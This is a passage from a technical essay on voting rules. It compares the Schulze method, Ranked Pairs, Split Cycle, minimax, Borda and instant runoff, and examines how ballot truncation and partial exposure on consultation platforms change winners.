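A direct majority is a path, so any candidate Split Cycle excludes also loses under the Schulze method. Holliday and Pacuit prove the same for Ranked Pairs. So when Split Cycle leaves a single winner, all three rules elect the same candidate.

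They argue for direct defeats on grounds of legitimacy. In one of their six-candidate examples, the Schulze method excludes d because of a chain of majorities from a to d, each with a margin of 4, even though d beats a by 2. They doubt that anybody could explain this result to the supporters of d. On the 21 ballots, the complaint applies more to Ranked Pairs, which elects a although 11 of the 21 voters prefer d to a.

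The drawback of Split Cycle is that it produces more ties than the Schulze method. Holliday and Pacuit generated 10,000 elections with 10 candidates and 5,001 voters, each of whom chose a ranking at random. Split Cycle left more than one winner in about 20% of these elections, and the Schulze method did in about 2%. Holliday and Pacuit regard random rankings as close to a worst case and expect far fewer ties in practice.

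They also argue that the extra decisiveness has a drawback. In simulations with seven candidates, the Schulze method sometimes had fewer winners than Split Cycle. In more than half of those elections, it excluded a candidate who would have won if a certain rival had not run, even though a majority preferred that candidate to the rival. For Ranked Pairs, the share was around 85% in a smaller set of simulations with six or seven candidates.

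A group that can hold a second vote loses little by using Split Cycle. If the same 21 people choose between a and d in a runoff, d wins by 11 to 10. A group that must name one winner from one set of ballots would have to draw lots or adopt a tie-breaking rule, such as the Schulze method.

### The rules side by side

The entries for Condorcet-consistent rules refer to elections with four or more candidates.

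| Rule | Condorcet | Smith | Monotonicity | Clones | Reversal symmetry | Participation | Reinforcement | Later-no-harm | Usual number of winners | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | One | Short |
| Ranked Pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with suitable tie-breaking | Yes | No | No | No | One | Short, unless many majorities are equal |
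| River | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | One | Short |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | One, sometimes two or three | Short |
| Minimax | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | One | Short |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Several if there is a cycle | Short |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | For rankings only | No | One | Long with many candidates |
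| Instant runoff | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | One | Short |
| Borda | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | One | Short |
| Plurality | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | One | Short |

The choice of voting rule should depend heavily on who controls the list of candidates. If anyone can nominate a person or submit a slightly altered proposal, minimax, Copeland, Kemeny, Borda and plurality are unsuitable because they are not independent of clones (see the clones column). If a neutral body fixes a short list, minimax becomes much more attractive because it is simple and satisfies positive and negative involvement. The Schulze method, Ranked Pairs and Copeland lack both of these involvement properties. Split Cycle has both and is also independent of clones.

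The best reason to choose instant-runoff voting is later-no-harm, the guarantee that ranking a second choice never hurts the first. An organisation whose members would otherwise list only one name can truthfully promise them this. But it has to accept that extra support can make a candidate lose, and that the rule may eliminate a Condorcet winner early, as it did in Burlington, which later repealed the system.

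Speed should rarely matter. Schulze timed four rules on a million test elections with 100 candidates each, using a single laptop thread. Minimax took 8.5 seconds, the Schulze method 47.4, River 624.7 and Ranked Pairs 760.3. Even Ranked Pairs took less than a thousandth of a second per election.

Kemeny's rule and Ranked Pairs are exceptions. The number of possible rankings under Kemeny's rule grows from 24 with four candidates to 3,628,800 with ten. Better algorithms avoid checking them all, but no known algorithm is fast for every large election. With Ranked Pairs, the winner can depend on the order in which equal majorities are considered. Finding everyone who could win under some order is computationally hard, which is why Holliday and Pacuit limited their Ranked Pairs simulations to seven candidates. A bylaw can avoid this problem by fixing the order in advance, for example by the chair's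 ballot.

No Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation or reinforcement when picking winners, so these properties cannot help in choosing among such rules. They are, however, the main reason to consider giving up Condorcet consistency.

### The case for scoring rules

A ballot that ranks x above y never gives y more points than x. Adding the ballot therefore cannot move y from behind x to ahead of x, so apart from ties no voter can regret having voted. Under the Schulze method, the votes of the two badc voters changed the winner from a to d. Under Borda, d wins with or without their ballots, and the totals without them are 37 for d, 34 for c, 28 for a and 15 for b.

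Point totals also add up across districts. In the two-district example in the previous section, a won both districts but lost the combined election to c under the Schulze method. Under the Borda count, a gets 11 points, b 10 and c 9 in the first district, and a gets 8, c 7 and b 0 in the second. The combined totals are 19 for a, 16 for c and 10 for b, so a wins the combined election too. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all candidates alike and has this consistency, called reinforcement, must be a scoring rule, possibly with further scoring rules to break its ties.

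Anyone can check a Borda total by hand, without learning about the paths used in the Schulze method. The Borda rule also never elects a Condorcet loser, because such a candidate receives less than half the votes in every pairwise comparison and so has a below-average total.

A Condorcet winner can lose under the Borda count. If a had not stood in the 21-ballot election, c would have been the Condorcet winner, but the Borda totals would have been 28 for d, 27 for c and 8 for b. Although 12 voters prefer c to d and only nine prefer d to c, d would have won because it beats b by a larger margin than c does.

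Under Borda, even a candidate whom most voters rank first can lose. If 11 voters submit xyz and 10 submit yzx, y beats x by 31 points to 22. Supporters of the rule reply that y is the better compromise, since nobody ranks y last and 10 voters rank x last. That argument is reasonable when the rankings are sincere and z is a serious candidate, but much weaker if z is on the ballot only to widen the point gap between y and x on those 10 ballots.

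The most serious practical objection to the Borda count is that it is open to manipulation. Suppose c's supporters nominate a second candidate so similar to c that every voter ranks the newcomer directly below c. Then c gains a point from each of the 21 ballots and rises to 55, while d rises only to 48 and a to 46. The Borda winner changes from d to c, although no one has changed their mind about the original four candidates. Voters can also change the winner by submitting false rankings. With only the original four candidates, if six of the eight acdb voters move d to the bottom, d drops to 33 points and their second choice, c, wins with 34.

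Borda works best for a panel that has a fixed list of candidates and no stake in the result, especially if several branches vote separately and want to combine their totals. In a contested election with open nominations, satisfying the participation criterion does not make up for losing majority rule and protection against clones.

### How often the choice changes the winner

Condorcet-consistent rules can elect different candidates only when there is no Condorcet winner. Even then, Holliday notes that with three candidates and no tied comparisons, minimax, Ranked Pairs, River, Split Cycle and the Schulze method all elect the candidate with the smallest loss.

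The two American contests without a Condorcet winner, out of the 538 in the first section, each had a cycle of exactly three candidates. With strength measured by margins, all five rules would have elected Yusra Arab in Minneapolis and Mike Hutchinson in Oakland. The five rules would therefore have elected the same winner as one another in each of the 538 contests.

Holliday and Pacuit compared Split Cycle with the Schulze method on 315 real elections from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The elections had between 3 and 242 candidates and between 4 and 14,081 voters. The two rules produced the same set of winners in every election.

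Simulations give larger differences. The figure of almost 99% agreement between the Schulze method and minimax comes from random elections by Wright. Schulze's own tests, a million for each number of candidates, give these rates:

| Rules | 4 candidates | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze and minimax | 95.0% | 92.3% | 99.2% |
| Schulze and River | 92.2% | 66.5% | 21.8% |
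| Schulze and Ranked Pairs | 86.6% | 58.2% | 12.2% |
| Ranked Pairs and River | 93.0% | 70.8% | 14.5% |
| Minimax and Ranked Pairs | 81.6% | 52.9% | 12.1% |

Minimax and Ranked Pairs disagreed in 18.4% of the four-candidate tests, so at least that share had no Condorcet winner, compared with 0.4% of the American contests. The tests therefore don't predict how often the rules would disagree in real elections, but they do show which rules tend to elect the same candidate when cycles are common. The Schulze method usually agrees with minimax, and the lowest rate of agreement, with eight candidates, is 91.8%. Schulze counts this in his method's favour because minimax has a simple justification, which is that it elects the candidate whose worst defeat is weakest. An organisation that moves from minimax to the Schulze method will seldom see a different result, but it gains independence of clones.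 Moving to Ranked Pairs would change more results, though still only when there is a cycle.

The choice between a Condorcet-consistent rule and instant-runoff voting matters more often. McCune and colleagues studied it with data from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. They placed each state's voters on a line of length 1 according to how liberal or conservative the respondents called themselves. In each simulated election, they drew three or four of the 100,001 voters at random as candidates, and the other voters ranked them by distance. They ran 100,000 elections for each combination of state, number of candidates and set of assumptions about voters.

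More than 99% of these elections had a Condorcet winner, so the choice of Condorcet-consistent rule made almost no difference. Instant-runoff winners were more extreme than Condorcet winners. With four candidates, a polarised electorate and full, accurate rankings, the average distance from the median voter in Alaska was 0.132 for instant-runoff winners and 0.097 for Condorcet winners. In Vermont the distances were 0.067 and 0.059.

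The gap shrank when McCune and colleagues let some voters abstain, misjudge the candidates' positions or rank only the candidates near them. In Alaska it fell by about a third, and in many states it almost vanished, mainly because of the short ballots. Under these assumptions, Borda and Bucklin winners were sometimes closer to the median than Condorcet winners. Equal average distances weaken the argument that a Condorcet-consistent rule will reliably produce more moderate winners than an instant runoff. They do not mean that the two rules elect the same people, since one may choose a candidate to the left of the median and the other a candidate equally far to the right.

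## How cutting ballots short changes the winner

An organiser who expects many candidates may ask each voter for only a few names. On the 21 ballots, a limit of two names stops d from winning, and the new winner depends on how the count measures the strength of a majority.

### The 21 ballots with two places

Suppose each voter lists only a first and a second choice. Under bottom completion, every ballot then loses one comparison, the one between its third and fourth choices:

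| Pair | Full ballots | Top two | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 8 to 13 | 8 to 6 | 7 for b |
| a and c | 14 to 7 | 10 to 7 | 4 for a |
| a and d | 10 to 11 | 10 to 11 | none |
| b and c | 6 to 15 | 6 to 15 | none |
| b and d | 2 to 19 | 2 to 11 | 8 for d |
| c and d | 12 to 9 | 12 to 7 | 2 for d |

Candidate b now loses to everyone. The other three form a cycle in which a beats c by 10 to 7, c beats d by 12 to 7, and d beats a by 11 to 10. If majorities are measured by margin, the weakest is d over a, so a wins. If they are measured by winning votes, the weakest is a over c, so c wins.

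Taking the lost votes away one group at a time shows which of them matter:

| Votes removed from the full count | Winner under margins | Winner under winning votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | d | d |
| 7 for b over a | a | a |
| Also 4 for a over c | a | c |
| Also 8 for d over b and 2 for d over c | a | c |

d's strongest path to a depends on the majority for b over a, and the seven cdba and dcba voters supply more than half of that majority. When their ballots no longer rank b over a, a beats b, and d no longer ranks above a. Cutting the four dbac ballots short then matters only if majorities are measured by winning votes. It reduces the majority for a over c from 14 votes to 10, below the 11 for d over a, but the margin for a over c is 3, still larger than the margin of 1 for d over a. If each voter approved their two candidates instead of ranking them, c would win under either measure.

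With one name per ballot, a wins by plurality. The majority for d over a reverses because four cdba voters no longer count for d in that comparison, while only two badc voters no longer count for a. With three names per ballot, the ballots are equivalent to full rankings, so d wins again.

### Top-k rules and their worst cases

Ayadi and colleagues treat a count of short ballots as an approximation of the count that full ballots would give. They take a full profile, cut every ballot to its first k names, build the pairwise table by bottom completion, and apply a voting rule unchanged to that table. This gives top-k versions of Copeland, Ranked Pairs and maximin. Maximin elects the candidate whose lowest support in any pairwise comparison is highest, and on full rankings it is the same as minimax.

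They judge each approximation by how often it elects the original winner, and by how bad its winner can be in the worst case. For the worst case, they divide the original winner's score on the full ballots by the score of the top-k winner, also on the full ballots, and look for the profile that makes this ratio largest. With m candidates, the results are:

| Rule | Largest possible ratio | With 12 candidates and 3 names |
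|---|---|---|
| Borda, no points for unlisted candidates | k/(m − 1) + 2m(m − k − 1)/(k(2m − k − 1)) | about 3.5 |
| Maximin | between m − k and m − k + 1 | between 9 and 10 |
| Copeland | no limit | no limit |

The Schulze method gives candidates no score, so these ratios do not apply to it, but the idea behind the Copeland result does. In an example with four candidates, 26 voters each list their top two in order. Two voters submit each of the 12 possible lists, and two more submit ab. Candidate a then beats every rival by 12 to 10 and is the Condorcet winner, so the Schulze method must elect a. In each of these comparisons, four voters list neither candidate. If everyone who left a off the list would have ranked a last, a would lose each comparison by 14 to 12 on the full ballots and would be the Condorcet loser.

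No counting rule can prevent this, because the short ballots are the same whether those voters rank candidate *a* third or fourth. How much it matters depends on how often real or realistic ballots come close to such a profile.

### Simulated voters

To estimate this, Ayadi and colleagues generated ballots with the Mallows model, which treats each voter's ranking as a noisy copy of one reference ranking. A ranking that orders d pairs of candidates differently from the reference has probability proportional to φ^d, where φ ranges from 0 to 1. At φ = 0 all voters agree, and at φ = 1 every ranking is equally likely. With seven candidates, the exact reverse of the reference ranking is about 1,800 times less likely than the reference itself at φ = 0.7, but about nine times less likely at φ = 0.9.

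They did not test the Schulze method. Stein (2023), in *Partially Informed Elections*, did, along with Bucklin, plurality with runoff, and Coombs, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places. Stein used four to seven candidates, 100 to 2,000 voters and values of φ from 0.7 to 1, with 1,000 profiles for each combination, or 112,000 elections in all. Both sets of simulations include elections with seven candidates and two names per ballot, so the results can stand side by side. The figures show how often the short ballots gave the same result as the full ones:

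| φ | Voters | Maximin | Ranked Pairs | Schulze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 500 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 74% | 73% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 87% | 86% | 85% |
| 1 | 100 | 52% | 56% | 47% |
| 1 | 500 | 53% | 52% | 50% |

The three rules respond similarly to truncation. Some of the gap for the Schulze method in small electorates may come from different scoring, because Stein required the whole set of winners to match, while Ayadi and colleagues compared single winners after breaking ties.

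Longer lists help, but how much they help depends on the voters. These are Stein's figures for the Schulze method with seven candidates:

| Voters | φ | 1 name | 2 names | 3 names | 4 names | 5 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 50% | 65% | 75% | 81% | 88% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 91% | 96% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 34% | 47% | 57% | 67% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 41% | 52% | 62% | 71% | 84% |

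The model itself produces most of this pattern. At φ = 0.9, the top candidate in the reference ranking gets about 19.2% of first places on average and the next candidate 17.3%. That is a lead of two votes among 100 voters, which chance can easily reverse, but 38 votes among 2,000. The same candidate also tends to win the one-to-one comparisons, so in a large electorate first choices alone usually identify the Condorcet winner. At φ = 1, no candidate has an advantage. Each majority arises by chance, and the missing places matter as much as the listed ones however many people vote.

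Real voters' ballots are rarely noisy copies of a single ranking. Voters form factions, as on the 21 ballots, where eight voters put candidate a first and seven put a last. The high success rates at φ = 0.7 may therefore not hold for a divided organisation, while the rates at φ = 1 apply to an electorate with no shared opinions.

Averaged over all settings, plurality with runoff kept its full-ballot result in 86% of Stein's elections, the Schulze method and Bucklin in 82% each (the Schulze method was about 0.4 points higher), and Coombs in 79%. Despite their similar averages, Bucklin and the Schulze method differed widely at particular ballot lengths. Bucklin's result never changed once ballots listed at least half of the candidates, because some candidate almost always has a majority by that point and lower places don't count under Bucklin. With four candidates, 100 voters and φ = 1, ballots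 listing two names kept the full-ballot result in 100% of elections under Bucklin and 72% under the Schulze method. With one name, the figures were 44% and 55%.

The 21 ballots show why the rules differ:

| Rule | One name | Two names | Full ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze, margins | a | a | d |
| Schulze, winning votes | a | c | d |
| Ranked Pairs, margins | a | a | a |
| Bucklin | a | c | c |
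| Plurality with runoff | a | d | d |
| Instant runoff | a | d | d |

Plurality with runoff chooses its two finalists, a and d, by counting first places, which truncation doesn't change. It then only has to compare a with d, and keeping two names on each of these ballots preserves that comparison completely. Such stability is a weak reason to prefer a rule. Plurality's winner never changes when ballots get shorter, because plurality counts only first places.

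Ayadi and colleagues found the same tendency among scoring rules. Truncation affected the Harmonic rule least. This rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, so it is close to plurality. In their tests with 20 candidates, 2,000 voters and φ = 0.9, the Harmonic rule needed six names per ballot to identify its full-ballot winner, and the other rules needed eight.

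They also drew random samples of voters from the 2002 election in Dublin North, which had 12 candidates. With 50 voters ranking three candidates each, the pairwise rules elected the same winner as with full ballots in about 75% of samples, compared with 82% for the single transferable vote and 92% for the Harmonic rule. In large samples, the match rose to 100%. A three-name ballot is therefore much more likely to change the winner for a committee of 50 choosing among a dozen options than for a city.

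### Limits on real ballots

Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, shortened the ballots of 1,171 real elections by computer. Most were Scottish council elections, which they recounted as if there were one seat. They used instant-runoff voting and left out any election in which a candidate had a majority of first places, since a limit could not change the winner there. For each limit, they counted only elections with enough candidates for the limit to matter:

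| Names allowed | Elections | Same winner as without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,171 | 76.1% |
| 2 | 1,139 | 89.7% |
| 3 | 1,073 | 96.8% |
| 4 | 926 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 708 | 99.7% |

These rates are far better than random rankings would give. They do not apply directly to the Schulze method, because an instant runoff counts a lower choice only after eliminating the choices above it, while a Condorcet rule uses every listed comparison from the start.

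Dickerson and colleagues constructed an example with 500 voters and four candidates in which the winner depends on how many names each ballot keeps. A is the Condorcet winner on the full ballots. Instant runoff elects B when ballots are cut to one name, D with two and A with three. The Schulze method also elects B with one name and A with three. With two names there is a cycle, and the Schulze method elects A if defeats are measured by margins and C if they are measured by winning votes. Cutting the ballots to two names turns A's 254 to 246 victory over C into a 221 to 246 defeat, because it removes the preferences of 33 voters who ranked A third and C last.

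Counting more names per ballot can also make the Condorcet winner lose. In a 2012 election in North Ayrshire with 11 candidates, John Ferguson wins the recount at every limit from one to ten names except nine, where Joe Cullinane wins. In 21 of the elections that Dickerson and colleagues studied, the Condorcet winner wins at one limit, loses at a higher limit and wins again at an even higher one.

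All these recounts assume that voters would have listed the same favourites in the same order under the limit. But a voter who may list only three candidates has a reason to include one with a real chance of winning. Limits do seem to affect how people fill in their ballots. *Slate Size, Policy Caps, and Ballot Completion in Ranked-Choice Elections* reports a clear kink in ballot completion at the five-candidate cap in New York City's Democratic primaries.

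### Voters who stop early

When the ballot allows a full ranking, some voters still stop early, and they may differ from those who continue. If only one group of the 21 voters stops after two names, the winners are:

| Voters who stop | Vote they withdraw | Winner under margins | Winner under winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 acdb | d over b | d | a |
| 2 badc | d over c | a and d tie | d |
| 4 cdba | b over a | a | a |
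| 4 dbac | a over c | c and d tie | c |
| 3 dcba | b over a | a | a |

If the three dcba voters rank everyone, their favourite, d, wins. If they stop after d and c, their last choice, a, wins, because they no longer rank b over a, and that preference strengthened d's path to a. If the four dbac voters cut their ballots short, their last choice, c, can win under winning votes or tie with d under margins. An earlier section showed that adding lower choices can also hurt a voter's favourite, so neither a short ballot nor a full one is always safe.

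Something similar could have happened in Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, where the candidates were Nick Begich, Sarah Palin and Mary Peltola. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (McCune and Naber, 2026) lists the ballots in full. Peltola won the instant runoff, but Begich was the Condorcet winner, beating Peltola by 87,888 to 79,446 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,621. Of Palin's voters, 34,078 ranked Begich second and Peltola last, and another 21,237 listed only Palin. McCune and colleagues point out that Peltola would have become the Condorcet winner if about 8,500 more Palin supporters had listed only Palin. So about a quarter of the 34,078 could have elected Peltola, their last choice, under any Condorcet-consistent rule by leaving out their second choice.

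Such ballots are common. McCune and colleagues cite competitive American elections in which the median share of voters listing only one candidate was 35% with three candidates and 34% with four. They used these rates to set the amount of truncation in their simulations of the states. In four-candidate elections with polarised electorates, when voters left out candidates far from their own position, the average distance from the median voter rose from 0.101 to 0.144 for the Condorcet winner, but only from 0.142 to 0.148 for the instant-runoff winner. Centrist candidates need second and third choices from both sides to win their comparisons, and those are the rankings these voters leave out. When voters instead stopped ranking at random, the results of the two rules stayed further apart in Michigan, the state they examine most closely.

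Other recent studies of real ballots examine what would have happened if voters had ranked more candidates. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) covers 110 ranked-choice elections in New York City, Alaska and Portland, Oregon, and reports that completing the ballots that had run out of names could plausibly have changed three outcomes. In Scotland, where voters may rank as few candidates as they like, McCune and Naber found that 27.9% of ballots had run out by the final round. Extending the short ballots in proportion to the longer ones changed only 3.5% of seats. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) also extends the Scottish ballots, based on longer ballots with the same first choices, and finds a limited effect on proportionality.

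This is reassuring for the single transferable vote, because many of these ballots had already helped to elect someone before they ran out, but it is weaker evidence about Condorcet rules. Almost all the American contests in Todd and Volić's data had a Condorcet winner on the ballots as cast, including the short ones. Voluntary truncation in public elections therefore rarely creates a cycle, though it could still change who the Condorcet winner is.

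### Testing a ballot length in advance

An organiser can find out how risky a limit is from a trial set of full rankings, such as the complete ballots from an earlier election or a poll of members willing to rank everyone:

1. Fix the measure of strength, then find the Schulze winner on the full ballots.
2. Cut every ballot to its first k names, apply bottom completion and count again, for every k from 1 up to the number of candidates minus two.
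3. Find the shortest length from which the winner stays the same all the way up to the full ballots. One matching result at a short length is not enough, as North Ayrshire shows.
4. Draw a new set of ballots at random from the trial set, returning each ballot before the next draw, until there are as many as the expected number of voters. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on the new set, and do this 1,000 times.
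5. For each length, record the share of the 1,000 sets in which the winner differs from the full-ballot winner.

On the 21 ballots, step 3 gives a minimum of three names under either measure. The random draws matter because a single set of ballots can hide the risk that shortening them changes the winner. Dickerson and colleagues made such draws from the ballots of a 2014 city council election in Berkeley, California. On the full set of ballots, Lori Droste wins the instant runoff at every ballot length, and with uncut ballots she wins the last round by 2,072 votes to 2,056. In 386 of 1,000 random sets of 1,001 ballots, the winner depended on the length.

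To test what happens when voters choose to stop ranking early, the organiser can set no limit on ballot length and shorten only some ballots, first at random and then one faction at a time, as in the table for the 21 voters. If the winner changes when a small faction stops early, the organiser should state clearly in the voting instructions that unlisted candidates count as tied for last, and that ranking them lets the voter oppose the worst of them.

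Recounting cannot show whether voters would choose different names under a limit. To find out, the organiser can give a random half of the trial group a short ballot and the other half a full one, then compare the first few names on each.

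## When voters have compared only some of the options

An online consultation can collect hundreds of proposals, far more than anyone will rank. Platforms usually show each participant a few and combine the results. An option is usually missing from one of these ballots because the platform did not show it, and the count has to treat it differently from options a voter chose to leave unranked.

### Why bottom completion fails here

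Suppose 400 voters see option x and 100 see option y, including 40 who see both. Of those 40, 30 prefer y. Bottom completion puts x above y on the 360 ballots that list x but not y and on 10 of the shared ballots. It puts y above x on the 60 ballots that list y but not x and on the other 30 shared ballots. So x wins by 370 to 90, although three quarters of the voters who saw both options prefer y.

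Write E(x) for the number of ballots that list x, and L[x,y] for the number that list both options and put x above y. Under bottom completion:

N[x,y] − N[y,x] = (E(x) − E(y)) + (L[x,y] − L[y,x])

In the example, this is 300 − 20 = 280. The first bracket measures only how often the platform showed each option, and the second measures what voters think.

Drawing the options at random does not solve the problem. If 1,000 voters each rank five of 100 options, each option appears on about 50 ballots, and the difference between two options' appearance counts has a standard deviation of about 10. Only about two ballots list both options, so chance outweighs the voters' preferences in almost every pair. An organiser can make the first bracket zero by giving every option exactly the same number of appearances, but that is hard when voters leave halfway or new proposals arrive late.

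### Counting only the ballots that list both options

Listed-only counting includes a ballot in a comparison only if the ballot lists both options. It uses L[x,y] as the support for x over y and L[y,x] as the opposition, so y beats x by 30 to 10 in the example. *Ranking with Confidence* (Zhang, 2026) recommends leaving out the other ballots because bottom completion treats a lack of knowledge as disapproval. The paper names the Schulze method among the rules that bottom completion can distort.

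The convention suits sets that an organiser has assigned. It works badly on lists of favourites, as the top-two ballots of the 21 voters show:

| Pair | Full ballots | Top two, listed-only |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 8 to 13 | 0 to 2 |
| a and c | 14 to 7 | 8 to 0 |
| a and d | 10 to 11 | no comparisons |
| b and c | 6 to 15 | no comparisons |
| b and d | 2 to 19 | 0 to 4 |
| c and d | 12 to 9 | 4 to 3 |

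The four remaining majorities form a cycle in which a beats c, c beats d, d beats b and b beats a. Measured by margins, the weakest majority is c over d, so d wins. Measured by winning votes, the weakest is b over a, with two supporters, so a wins.

Candidate d also wins on the full ballots, but the agreement is a coincidence. Each of the 21 voters listed exactly one of a and d, which is enough to show that d leads a by 11 to 10. Listed-only counting ignores all 21 voters in this comparison. Under margins, it also ranks b second because two voters put b above a, but b comes last when the full ballots are counted.

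Some platforms combine the two situations by showing a voter ten options and asking for the best three. The seven options the voter saw but did not name belong below those three, and the ballot should not count in comparisons involving options outside the ten. The platform therefore has to record which options each voter saw as well as which they ranked.

### How many comparisons each pair receives

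Suppose n voters each rank k options, drawn at random from m. There are C(m, k) possible sets of k options, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. A set that contains two particular options has k − 2 places left for the other m − 2, so C(m − 2, k − 2) sets contain both. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that a voter compares the pair:

k(k − 1) / (m(m − 1))

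On average, then, n × k(k − 1) / (m(m − 1)) voters compare each pair. For 1,000 voters:

| Options in total | Options per voter | Comparisons per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 20 | 38.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 52.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 357.1 |

If each voter compares five randomly chosen options out of 100, no voter compares about 650 of the 4,950 pairs. Too few voters compare each of the other pairs to reveal a modest majority reliably. If 55% of the electorate prefers x to y, x leads the count about 40% of the time and y leads about 30% of the time. Otherwise, the pair is tied or nobody has compared it.

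Distinguishing a 55–45 split from a tie at the usual 95% level requires a margin of error of at most five percentage points. With N comparisons, the margin is about 1.96 × √(0.25/N), which falls to 0.05 when N is about 384. On average, one in 495 voters compares any given pair, so 384 comparisons of that pair require about 190,000 voters.

Even that estimate is optimistic, because when the true split is 55–45, a sample of 384 comparisons comes out clearly in favour of x only about half the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 780 comparisons per pair, or 387,000 voters. And if the electorate were evenly divided on all 4,950 pairs, about 250 would still pass the 95% test by chance.

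Both k and m enter the formula roughly as squares, so doubling the length of the lists or halving the number of options produces about four times as many comparisons per pair. Doubling the number of voters only doubles that number.

Bentert and Skowron (2019), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, simulated elections with 50 candidates and up to 1,000 voters, each ranking a random set of candidates. For minimax, they used listed-only counting and divided the number of voters who preferred a candidate to a rival by the number who had compared the two. They measured how close the winner's score on the full rankings came to the best score. For the Borda count, two candidates per voter and a few hundred voters were usually enough. Minimax needed about eight candidates per voter and around 1,000 voters.

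The formula shows why Borda needs less data than minimax. If 500 voters each rank two of 50 candidates, each pair is compared only 0.4 times on average, but each candidate takes part in an average of 20 comparisons. Borda needs only the overall share of comparisons that each candidate wins, while minimax needs results for every pair. If 1,000 voters each rank eight candidates, each pair is compared about 23 times on average. Bentert and Skowron did not test the Schulze method, but it probably needs about as much data as minimax because it uses the same pairwise counts and usually elects the same candidate.

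For minimax, lists of favourites usually gave better results than random sets, although they did much worse when voters and candidates were spread along a single line. Asking voters for their favourites is worth considering if they can realistically look through every option.

### When some options get more attention

Real platforms rarely show options equally often. On Polis, a platform for public consultations, participants see short statements one at a time, vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and may add their own statements. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and the median number of votes per participant was 32.5. In a conversation with these values, about 21 participants would vote on both statements in any given pair if the platform showed all statements equally often.

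The platform's formula for choosing the next statement gives more weight to new statements and to those that have attracted agreement, so statements are not shown equally often. Other things being equal, a statement with unanimous agreement has 121 times the weight of one with unanimous disagreement after ten votes, and 961 times after 30. If the first few participants pass on a statement, later participants may rarely see it. Gelauff notes that a software error made the selection uniform from March 2025 to July 2026, so the same platform has collected data under two very different patterns of exposure.

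Approval ballots cannot produce a majority cycle when every voter judges every option, but partial exposure removes this guarantee. Suppose one voter sees x and y and approves only x, a second sees y and z and approves only y, and a third sees z and x and approves only z. Under listed-only counting, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

Unequal exposure also affects which majorities count as strong. Here are three results that might come from the same consultation:

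| Result | Margin | Ratio | Winning votes | Margin ÷ √comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 to 180 | 40 | 1.22 | 220 | 2.0 |
| 18 to 2 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 3.6 |
| 2 to 0 | 2 | unlimited | 2 | 1.4 |

Margins and winning votes put the 55% majority first because 400 people happened to see that pair. Ratio corrects for this, but ranks two votes to none as the strongest result. The measure in the last column is how far each result is from what an evenly divided electorate would produce by chance. This measure meets the conditions that the Schulze proofs place on a measure of strength, and it gives a more sensible order here. It still favours pairs that many people have seen, though less than margins do.

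No measure can correct for which voters compared a pair. In the top-two example, the eight voters who compared a with c were all acdb voters, so a's 14 to 7 majority over c became 8 to 0. On a platform, people who stay for 50 statements may differ from those who leave after five, and only late arrivals can judge a late proposal. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) adapts committee elections to platforms like Polis. Its methods require control over which comments each participant sees. It suggests a submission deadline because its guarantees do not cover comments that arrive too late for enough people to vote on them.

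### How paths can magnify sampling error

When the measured strengths of the links are noisy, the Schulze method's search for the strongest path tends to find paths whose links have all been overestimated by chance.

Suppose an electorate is evenly divided on every pair of 100 options, and 20 random voters compare each pair. The direct link from a to b has a 5.8% chance of being 14 to 6 or better. There are also 98 paths through one other option, and the chance that at least one of them has two links this strong is about 28%. On average, there are 1.8 paths this strong with two options in between, and about ten with three. Strong-looking paths therefore connect most pairs in both directions by chance alone, and the few most extreme links decide the ranking.

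A handful of votes can also overrule hundreds. Suppose 400 voters compare each pair of a, b and c. Then a late option, x, receives eight comparisons:

| Majority | Votes |
|---|---|
| a over b | 220 to 180 |
| b over c | 215 to 185 |
| c over a | 210 to 190 |
| x over a | 2 to 0 |
| b over x | 2 to 1 |
| c over x | 2 to 1 |

Without x, the weakest majority is c over a, so a wins. With x in the race, x wins under margins. Its path to every rival starts with its 2 to 0 victory over a, a margin of 2, while every path to x ends with a margin of 1. x also wins under winning votes and under the measure in the last column of the previous table.

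Ratio elects c. The path from c through x to a has a ratio of 2, which is higher than the ratio of any majority based on 400 votes, and the path continues from a to b. In both cases a loses because of eight comparisons involving x, compared with 1,200 among a, b and c.

The organiser can prevent this by setting, before looking at the results, a minimum number of comparisons that every option needs to enter the final count. The organiser can also resample the ballots at random many times, as in the test of ballot length, recount each sample, and report how often each option wins. If the winner changes in a third of the runs, the data do not determine which option should win.

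### When no comparisons connect two options

Two branches of an organisation might each judge only their own proposals. Every link between the two groups of proposals is then a 0 to 0 tie. Any path from one group to the other includes such a link, so the strongest path in each direction is a tie, and the method ranks no proposal in one group above any in the other. The winners of both groups are joint winners overall.

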